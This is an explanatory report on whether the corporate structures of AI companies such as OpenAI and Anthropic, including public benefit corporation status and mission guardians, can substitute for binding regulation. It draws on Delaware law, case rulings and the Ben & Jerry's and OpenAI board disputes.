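# Corporate Structure and Binding Regulation as Checks on Advanced AI Companies

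## What would a company's own structure have to do to replace regulation?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have adopted legal structures that few other large businesses use. Their founders worried that a company guided only by profit would take too many risks with transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the companies' promises. OpenAI states in its charter that its primary duty is to humanity, and Anthropic committed in its certificate of incorporation to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind states much the same mission, although it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary publicly traded company.

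A company's own structure is a form of private governance, meaning the rules and powers that a company or industry sets up for itself through charters, contracts, boards and policies. Binding regulation comes from a public authority, applies whether or not a company agrees, and carries penalties for breach. To judge whether private governance could replace regulation, it helps to first understand how companies are controlled.

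### Who controls a company

Investors who put money into a company receive shares of its ownership, which usually carry votes. Shareholders use those votes to elect a board of directors. The board appoints, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the managers and staff who run the business day to day. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve or for a stated purpose. In an ordinary company, they serve the shareholders.

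The duty leaves directors considerable discretion. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, so a cautious board faces fairly little legal risk. Even so, profit tends to win when it conflicts with safety, according to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024). Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, treats shareholders' financial returns as the goal, and much else in business also favors profit. Anthropic's 2023 post *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* attributes this to the fact that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares.

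*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points to employees and big technology partners with a stake in future profits as sources of pressure besides votes. An AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power, so these employees and partners can push it towards profit without winning a board seat.

Three hybrid forms change parts of this arrangement. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business.

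Under nonprofit control, a charity can appoint and remove the directors of a business. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI's business, in which investors and employees also own shares.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power Anthropic calls a failsafe.

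The foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees are mission guardians, which means investors did not choose them and they have the power to put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

### Why profit buys too little safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a deal, such as pollution from a factory. Anthropic expects AI's externalities, both good and bad, to be larger than any before, and gave this as its reason for departing from the normal corporate form.

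Suppose a company worth $500 billion is deciding whether to launch a new model. The launch would earn it $10 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage. The company can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, because the law does not normally make shareholders cover what a bankrupt company can't pay.

| | Gain from launch | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss at 1% | Expected result | Break-even risk |
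|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $10 billion | $500 billion | $5 billion | +$5 billion | 2% |
| Society | $10 billion | $5 trillion | $50 billion | −$40 billion | 0.2% |

The company launches because it expects to gain $5 billion, even though the expected loss to society as a whole is $40 billion. At any risk between 0.2% and 2%, the company can expect to profit from a launch whose expected cost to society exceeds its benefit.

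The profit motive gives a company some reason to invest in safety. Suppose that further testing would cost $8 billion and cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The testing would save the company an expected $4.5 billion, less than it costs, so the company would skip it even though it would save society an expected $45 billion. Lawsuits after a disaster could not fully compensate for the damage, which would exceed the payout by $4.5 trillion even if a court took everything the company had.

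The example leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain exceeded $40 billion, society should want the launch to go ahead, and a rule that blocked it would do harm. Any check on such a company therefore has to weigh benefits as well as dangers, which requires knowledge that is mostly inside the company.

This is a good argument for checks inside the company. A director with a duty to count the whole $5 trillion, and the standing to act on it, could decline the launch. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who hold that governments cannot make companies bear every cost they impose, and that avoiding a harm is often cheaper than cleaning it up. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add problems specific to AI. Regulators know less than the companies, the industry may influence them to serve its own interests, and governments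 that want AI for military advantage may not want to restrain it. But one company's refusal doesn't change a competitor's calculation, which still shows a gain of $5 billion.

### Seven tests for a check on an AI company

Accountability is a relation in which someone must answer to others who can learn the facts, judge them and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them, arguing that unless a sanction is at least possible, giving an account is only providing information without commitment. A veto also counts as a consequence.

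Transparency is not enough for accountability in this sense, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to examine what is disclosed. An AI company becomes more transparent when it publishes a safety framework (its policy on which AI capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses). Whether it is also accountable depends on who can act if the company breaches that framework.

From this definition and the launch example come seven tests. They apply equally to a charter, a board of trustees and a statute.

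1. Who sets the standard? Left to itself, the invented company would accept any risk up to 2%. In a self-governing industry the regulator and the regulated are the same, as Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* objects.
2. Can outsiders compel information? The 1% estimate sits in the company's own files. Somebody outside needs the power to demand it, above all when the company would rather not hand it over.
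3. Who can stop a dangerous act? Nobody could pay for the disaster afterwards, so a check that operates only after the launch comes too late.
4. What sanctions and compensation follow? A fine smaller than the $10 billion gain is a business expense, and victims need a source of money larger than the company.
5. Does the check cover every firm? A careful company protects no one if a careless one launches the same thing a month later.
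6. Can those under the rule undo it? A promise that a board or its shareholders may amend is weakest when keeping it has become expensive.
7. Can the affected public change the rule or the people who apply it? OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and gave only the vaguest reasons. IAI News' *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that the company, its staff and everyone else were at the mercy of four directors.

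Shareholders in an ordinary company do fairly well on these tests when protecting their own interests, because they can replace the directors, sue them and sell their shares. The public can do none of this, and it did not choose the mission guardians who act on its behalf.

Laws often fail some of the seven tests too. A statute with no one to enforce it produces no information or sanctions, and a legislature can repeal a good rule under pressure from the companies the rule covers. It would therefore be unfair to expect a corporate charter to pass every test. To replace regulation, a company's structure would have to do at least as well on the seven tests as a law that could realistically be passed and enforced.

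### Replacement, stopgap or complement

Some writers think private governance can replace regulation. Others treat a company's structure as a stopgap until regulation is in place, or as something that can only complement law.

In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies are better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems, in which everybody would gain from restraint but each has reason to cheat. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) favors private governance, combined with regulatory sandboxes, over US state laws. In a sandbox, an authority relaxes some rules while firms try out products under supervision. In *AI governance at a crossroads*, Laye hopes for a network of private institutes with less and less involvement from politicians. A City Journal commentary bluntly argues that nobody in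 government can or should try to work out the rules.

Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, expects self-regulatory organisations to become a primary means of governing AI in the United States in the near term, because Congress is slow and the Supreme Court has weakened federal agencies. At their strongest, these industry bodies write enforceable rulebooks, audit members and punish offenders by withdrawing membership, certification or market access. Gavoor sees antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, as the main obstacle. The proposal still relies on the federal government to support these bodies through its purchasing and later through legislation.

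Trusting a company's own charter or trustees is a much bolder step than trusting an industry body of that kind, which stands outside any single company. OpenAI and Anthropic built such internal structures but do not ask for that trust, and an article in Lawfare notes that both chief executives have called for regulation. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who held a mission guardian's powers on OpenAI's board until they left in November 2023, went further. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports their conclusion that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need outside regulation.

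Anthropic holds the stopgap position. When it presented its trust in 2023, it said that the laws and norms restraining other hazardous industries had "yet to catch up with AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few industry leaders deciding the technology's future, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described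 several of Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards it. The FAA-style proposal would give the government a power to stop launches that Anthropic's shareholders could not vote to remove. The value of a stopgap depends on the law that follows, however, and until then the public relies on the company's own restraint.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that corporate structure should complement regulation. They would have regulators scrutinise a company with strong internal governance less often, or give the company an advantage in winning government contracts, to offset some of the disadvantage that caution creates against ordinary competitors. They also suggest that government might appoint one or a few directors, but never a majority. Lévesque (2026) is more sceptical, finding in *Coming Soon*, a summary of the longer report, that the structures cannot withstand financial pressure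 and that stock-market listings make the pressure worse.

Some proposals mix public and private oversight. Google's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls for an industry-backed body under federal oversight to set safety standards and verify audits. The audits would be voluntary, so a company could escape the check by declining one. In all these mixed proposals, an impressive structure may lull regulators into doing less than they should, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider perhaps the greatest danger in the field.

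### Does corporate law already regulate AI?

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation of a thesis by Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, argues that corporate law already works as AI law. Companies make the most important decisions internally, about what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and corporate law reaches those decisions in several ways.

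Corporate form determines who has authority over safety. The duty of oversight requires a Delaware board to maintain systems that monitor the risks most central to the business, and a board that does not try to do so breaches its duty of loyalty. Product lawsuits can widen that duty. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager, and Gadinis reasons that a board can hardly treat users' safety as a side issue after such a verdict. Securities law also punishes companies that mislead investors. Cerence, which makes voice AI for cars, paid $30 million to settle claims that it had overstated adoption of its product.

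If the invented company's board installs a monitoring system, studies the 1% estimate, discloses the risk to investors and launches anyway, it has very probably complied with all these requirements. Shareholders are the main people who can enforce the duty of oversight, through a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and they expected to gain from the launch. Gadinis concedes in general terms that the law requires directors to be attentive and candid but leaves the choice itself to their discretion.

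In Gadinis's account, companies fill the regulatory gap with "corporate ordering", the internal rules they write for themselves. Microsoft has gone furthest, with a committee that drafts principles, an office that applies them and a review of sensitive uses that can reach the chief executive. Gadinis also describes a grave failure at OpenAI. In June 2025 the company's systems flagged a user's account for planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders judged that the case fell short of a threshold OpenAI had set itself, and they only deactivated the account. In February 2026 the user carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada.

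Gadinis does not conclude that structure is enough. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that "corporate form, on its own, will not save us" and calls for courts to examine whether companies make safety decisions through a proper process, with expert advice, named responsible officers and internal audits. By September Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, was calling for a written standard and independent auditors. He argues that a new federal agency would not work because a Supreme Court ruling in June lets the president dismiss the head of almost any agency at will.

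The same article goes too far in crediting companies with having written the European Union's AI Act in advance, "almost intact". Microsoft's principles predate the Act, but the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before any AI company published a safety framework. The Commission also took much of the Act's design from older product-safety law.

Gadinis's preferred model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up its own international committee to write standards, and insiders ran it for a quarter of a century. The standard-setters became independent only because a public authority, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed. In 2001 they became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a board of public regulators gained a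 veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

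## What does public benefit corporation status oblige a company to do?

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which created the form in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in short sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporate code. Ordinary corporate law governs everything else, so shareholders still elect the board unless the company arranges otherwise.

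### The duty to balance

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. The statute defines a benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders as such. Artistic, religious and technological effects count, and they need not be measurable. Vital Farms, a food company, lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its six benefits, according to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant.

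According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public benefit in its charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The company has changed this wording before. Its 2021 charter, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), aimed at "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

Section 365 requires directors to balance the company's public benefit against stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company materially affects. The statute does not rank or weight the three interests. A charter can add to this duty. OpenAI's, for example, requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security.

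The same section gives directors broad protection. The law treats them as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director "interested", so directors who gain when the share price rises may still weigh profit against safety. Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a charter shield directors from paying damages and let the company cover their legal costs.

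If the company in the launch example were a PBC, its directors could study the 1% chance of disaster, conclude that the model would do humanity more good than harm, and launch. They could also decline and forgo the $10 billion. Delaware law would very probably protect either decision. An ordinary board has much the same freedom to be cautious, but it has to justify its caution by the company's long-term value to shareholders, while a PBC's board can cite public safety as its reason.

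### Refusing a rich bid

That difference matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis illustrates it with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by turning it down, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police the public square. Directors of a PBC could have refused the offer on grounds of public benefit.

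The example somewhat overstates the pressure on an ordinary board. The duty to get the best price, known as the *Revlon* rule after a 1986 case, applies once directors have decided to sell control. Delaware courts have let boards reject high bids when the directors believed those bids undervalued the company. An ordinary board is legally vulnerable if it openly puts the public ahead of its shareholders. Craigslist's founders did roughly that when they adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect what they called a public-service mission. A Delaware court struck down the defence in 2010.

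In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the important American corporate cases, confirmed that PBC directors have no duty to take the best price. The decision, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), was the first by any court on the duties of PBC directors.

MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, needed cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered $20 million if they could convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares at a steep discount, which would raise their stake from about 25% to almost 85%. Investors with more than half the stock asked for a vote. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without one, and some of the investors sued.

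Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit, reasoning that a duty to maximise the price would contradict the statutory duty to balance. In addition, the investors had alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, not that its members had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. Cook left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly than its everyday decisions, but said this committee would almost certainly have passed the stricter test too.

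Gadinis is right about what public benefit corporation status permits. But it would also have protected Twitter's directors if they had distrusted Musk and sold to him anyway. In the only case so far, it protected directors who gave control to two lenders despite the objections of most stockholders, and nobody had to show that students benefited from this.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and on the day they file they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Ordinary corporations have no minimum holding for derivative suits, according to the online legal casebook H2O.

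Anthropic (2026) set the price of its shares at $83 when it listed on Nasdaq in November. At that price the threshold is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or about 24,100 shares.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. The rule for listed companies lowers the necessary stake to $2 million, which is 15,000 times smaller. A thousand people who each bought 25 shares for $2,075 could sue together. If the share price doubled, they would need only half as many shares.

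The lower threshold does not apply to unlisted companies. At a private PBC worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need 2% of the shares, or $10 billion of stock. The 2% rule applies to OpenAI's business as long as its shares are unlisted. Listing made Anthropic easier to hold to account in this respect, although it may also have increased the pressure for profit.

Two million dollars is beyond most individuals but well within reach of a pension fund, a wealthy donor or a group of early employees. In a derivative suit, however, plaintiffs must normally have owned stock when the board made the decision they object to, so an advocacy group cannot wait for a reckless launch and then buy shares in order to sue.

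People who own no stock cannot bring such a suit. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue over the injury under other laws, but not over the board's failure to give the public enough weight. The eight sections also give attorneys general and regulators no role in enforcing the benefit. Humanity is the beneficiary of Anthropic's charter, but enforcement depends on stockholders willing to spend their own money on a suit to make their company more cautious.

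### What a suit can win

A stockholder who meets the threshold must still overcome the protections that Section 365 gives directors. If the directors had no conflict of interest, the plaintiff must allege either that they failed to inform themselves about all three interests or that they committed waste, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the MPower ruling. Waste means that the company got essentially nothing in return, and courts call that standard "extreme and rarely satisfied".

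The statute does not limit the remedy to a court order, though Variant's essay describes that as the only one possible. Damages are unlikely, however, because of legal protections for directors and the usual clauses in company charters, and in a derivative suit any damages would go to the company. A plaintiff could realistically hope for an order that blocks a decision the board made without considering the public, or sends it back for proper consideration. The directors could then consider the public and make the same decision again, and no court would decide for them how to weigh profit against safety.

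Delaware lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records if they have a proper purpose, meaning one that serves an interest the law recognises. Cook criticised the MPower investors for suing without first using this right. Board minutes might show whether directors had ever discussed the 1% estimate, which is information an outsider could not get.

Lawsuits can also be too slow. The MPower investors filed their complaint in August 2025 and asked for a fast hearing. The court refused that request about two weeks later and dismissed the case the following July. Courts can move much faster in an emergency, but a plaintiff would first have to learn that a dangerous launch was coming.

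No court has yet enforced a PBC's public purpose. In 2025, Yosifon's *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation* found no published opinion interpreting the directors' duties. The MPower ruling has since interpreted them, but the plaintiffs were investors who wanted a better price, so the court did not have to decide whether the company had neglected its mission. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the ruling indicates a board with an informed, disinterested process and a rational purpose should have significant protection.

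### What companies report and how they behave

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts about the results and an overall assessment. A charter may require the company to publish the statement, issue it more often or use an outside standard, but the law does not. A stock market listing makes the statement harder to keep private, since anyone who buys one Anthropic share becomes a stockholder.

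The little research on compliance is discouraging. Variant's essay cites two 2018 publications on benefit corporations (the wider family of similar forms across American states), which found that reporting was inconsistent and that companies often ignored the reporting requirement. The law professor Michael Dorff examined the Securities and Exchange Commission filings of several listed PBCs. None gave meaningful details of how its board meant to balance purpose against profit, according to his 2024 book *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation*, as quoted by Yosifon.

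A 2024 study by Jens Dammann covered all 19 PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required more than an ordinary majority to weaken their stated mission. Of the other fifteen, thirteen required a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers evidently knew how to protect the mission in the same way but did not. Shareholders had sued four listed PBCs by 2024, though never over the duty to balance.

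These findings concern paperwork and voting rules, so they do not establish whether a PBC treats the public better than it would have as an ordinary company. That is harder to study because companies choose the status for themselves. Some indirect evidence comes from older laws that let directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and communities. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, cites a study which found that firms in states with such laws gave shareholders less priority but did not give more attention to anyone else.

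That result fits the worry that an AI company's board, once freed from shareholders' demands, may follow its own ideas, or management's, about what humanity needs. The listed PBCs in Dammann's study are also poor guides to how a company worth $1.5 trillion will behave. Warby Parker, for example, sells glasses, and its mistakes do not endanger many people.

### Dorff's defence and Yosifon's criticism

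Dorff accepts that the statutes enforce little. In a phrase Joo quotes, they are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". They help people who already want to run a responsible company keep doing so. A purpose in the charter gives directors a lawful reason to spend money on it and helps recruits and investors know what to expect. Dorff also suggests that when good investments are scarce, investors may have to accept the form because founders, workers and customers insist on it.

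The argument is somewhat persuasive in AI, where skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. Jan Leike left a senior safety post at OpenAI in 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Researchers who can leave may well have more influence over a company than a stockholder with $2 million in shares. But this check works only while they know what the company is doing and are still willing to leave, and a stock market listing can give them a large financial reason to stay.

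Given this weak enforcement, Yosifon sees no reason to expect PBCs to be gentler than other companies, and thinks some may be more extreme. Like other boards, a PBC's board has wide discretion over how to make money, but it also has discretion over what the company is for, and fewer people can challenge it. Yosifon imagines an AI company with an environmental mission whose board accepts calamitous local damage from its power supply because it believes that faster AI will help the environment overall. A board whose mission is humanity's long-term benefit could use the same reasoning to justify racing to build a dangerous model before a less careful rival does.

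Yosifon also suspects that PBC status weakens the duty of oversight, which Gadinis considers the main corporate law duty that applies to AI safety. A breach of that duty counts as bad faith, but under Section 365 a failure to balance interests normally does not, so PBC directors might escape liability where the two duties overlap. No court has decided the question, and a judge could reasonably hold that a board with no monitoring system at all has breached a separate duty that the protection for balancing does not cover.

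Joo makes the opposite criticism, that the form is largely redundant. Courts already defer to directors of ordinary corporations who spend money on public causes, as long as the directors could believe that shareholders might somehow gain. Occidental Petroleum's board committed $85 million to build and run a museum for its chief executive's art collection, and the Delaware courts accepted that the company might earn goodwill from it. In Joo's view, companies neglect the public because directors and shareholders profit from doing so, and an optional legal form doesn't change those incentives but gives a false impression of reform.

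The MPower ruling counts against the strongest version of Joo's argument, because it shows that PBC status makes a real legal difference when a company changes ownership. Joo's argument is closer to correct for everyday decisions about testing and releasing models. Dorff and Yosifon disagree mainly about what boards will do with their freedom, and the statute doesn't settle that. It depends on who chooses the directors, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to address with arrangements that go well beyond PBC status.

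### Dropping the status

A company can stop being a PBC by amending its charter. The statute once required 90% of stockholders to approve a conversion into a PBC, but legislators later reduced this to a majority. The current text sets no special vote for leaving, so under the ordinary rule the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, although share classes like Anthropic's can alter who holds that majority. Yosifon points out that, oddly, if a board proposed to drop the mission to serve only stockholders, only stockholders could sue to stop it.

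A charter can require a larger majority, but such clauses need careful drafting. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, required a two-thirds vote for certain changes. In 2024 a Delaware court let it move its legal home to Nevada with a simple majority because the clause did not mention such a move. A company can also keep its PBC status but lose most of its staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company that remained a PBC legally committed to human well-being.

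Elon Musk's AI company xAI gave up its benefit corporation status. It had incorporated as one in Nevada in 2023, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada's rules look stricter than Delaware's on paper because they require a yearly assessment and a public report.

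xAI ended its public benefit corporation status in May 2024 in a filing with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The filing was public, but xAI did not announce it, and the change went largely unnoticed for more than a year, until an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the documents and CNBC reported on them. According to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report, xAI had never published the expected impact reports. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

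Now that Anthropic is listed, federal securities rules would require it to publish any proposal to give up its PBC status before asking stockholders to vote. This would give employees, customers and legislators time to object, but under the PBC statute they could block the change only if they held enough stock.

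## What has happened when mission guardians overrode investors?

Public benefit status lets directors put the public first, but shareholders ordinarily still choose the directors. Mission guardians are meant to close that gap. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission could clash sharply with investors' returns: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI defied the investors and lost, while Anthropic's have had no public fight with its investors.

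### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for both profit and progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed that it would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations, while an independent board would protect the company's "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Unilever filled two of the eleven board seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

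For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors more than once considered suing Unilever but did not.

A dispute over sales in Israel ended this peace. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli law made this difficult by forbidding businesses to refuse customers based on where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired in December 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".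 The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had held $111 million of its shares. Zinger, who had been about to lose his licence, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business outright, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely.

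The board sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and it later set those purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The two sides then disagreed over which groups should get the money. An arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the board's first choices, and the board sued again in November 2024.

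In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 only the parent company's two appointees were left, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

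Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Both claims need some qualification. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results in those days, and a press report cited in the paper linked the fall to rising commodity costs. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK had also angered shareholders. The pension funds' sales and the lawsuits are firmer evidence of harm, though nobody has isolated their cost.

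As for the mission, the guardians failed to stop the sales but did get money for Palestinian farmers, which they would probably count as a partial success. Fried and Reiter see that money as a favour the directors extracted by holding up the company. (Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

The paper also argues that the directors strayed from their mandate, since the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and its charter called that mission "nonpartisan". But the same charter states a wish to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", so the directors had a reasonable case based on its text. Because the mission was so broad, each new group of directors had to decide what it required. OpenAI's mission uses an even broader phrase, "benefit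 all of humanity".

### OpenAI from charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. In 2019 the board moved the staff and the operating business into a for-profit company under the charity's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft later raised its commitment to as much as $13 billion, for a 49% stake.

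The new company capped the profits of investors and employees, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. The cap could be as high as 100 times the money invested. At that multiple, Microsoft would have hit the limit only after receiving:

$13 billion × 100 = $1.3 trillion.

The cap was therefore too high to affect anyone's behaviour much. OpenAI also told investors that they might lose everything and should view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

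OpenAI's guardians had far more formal power than those at Ben & Jerry's. They fully controlled the business, could dismiss its chief executive, and had no duty to make money for investors. They chose their own successors, and investors had no vote.

### Five days in November 2023

Altman and Brockman then sat on the board with four others: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

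Investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company collapse could not be their duty. One director replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first interim chief executive. By Wednesday Altman was back in charge, and D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to dismiss him, out of four, to remain on the board.

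Employees had a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI paid them partly in shares, which they could sell only when the company arranged it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing their own holdings at zero. In February 2024, a sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital went through that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But the letter does not prove that money was the main motive. The board had removed a popular leader and would not explain why, and some employees would probably have protested even if they had owned no shares.

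Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its capital. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. More importantly, Microsoft could offer the staff jobs. The directors may have been willing to see the company destroyed, but its employees would have taken their knowledge to a business with no mission guardians.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

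In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale completed a review of Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the old board's relationship with Altman and a loss of trust. It did not find that the old board had dismissed him over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

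Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently at least part of the motive for firing Altman. They rely on press reports that some directors feared he was commercialising products too fast and telling them too little about it. The board learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT only after the fact. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter concede that personal dislike could have been the real reason.

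The two readings overlap. Directors who are responsible for safety depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, so if they stop trusting that person, they have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. In the spring of 2026, former directors testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

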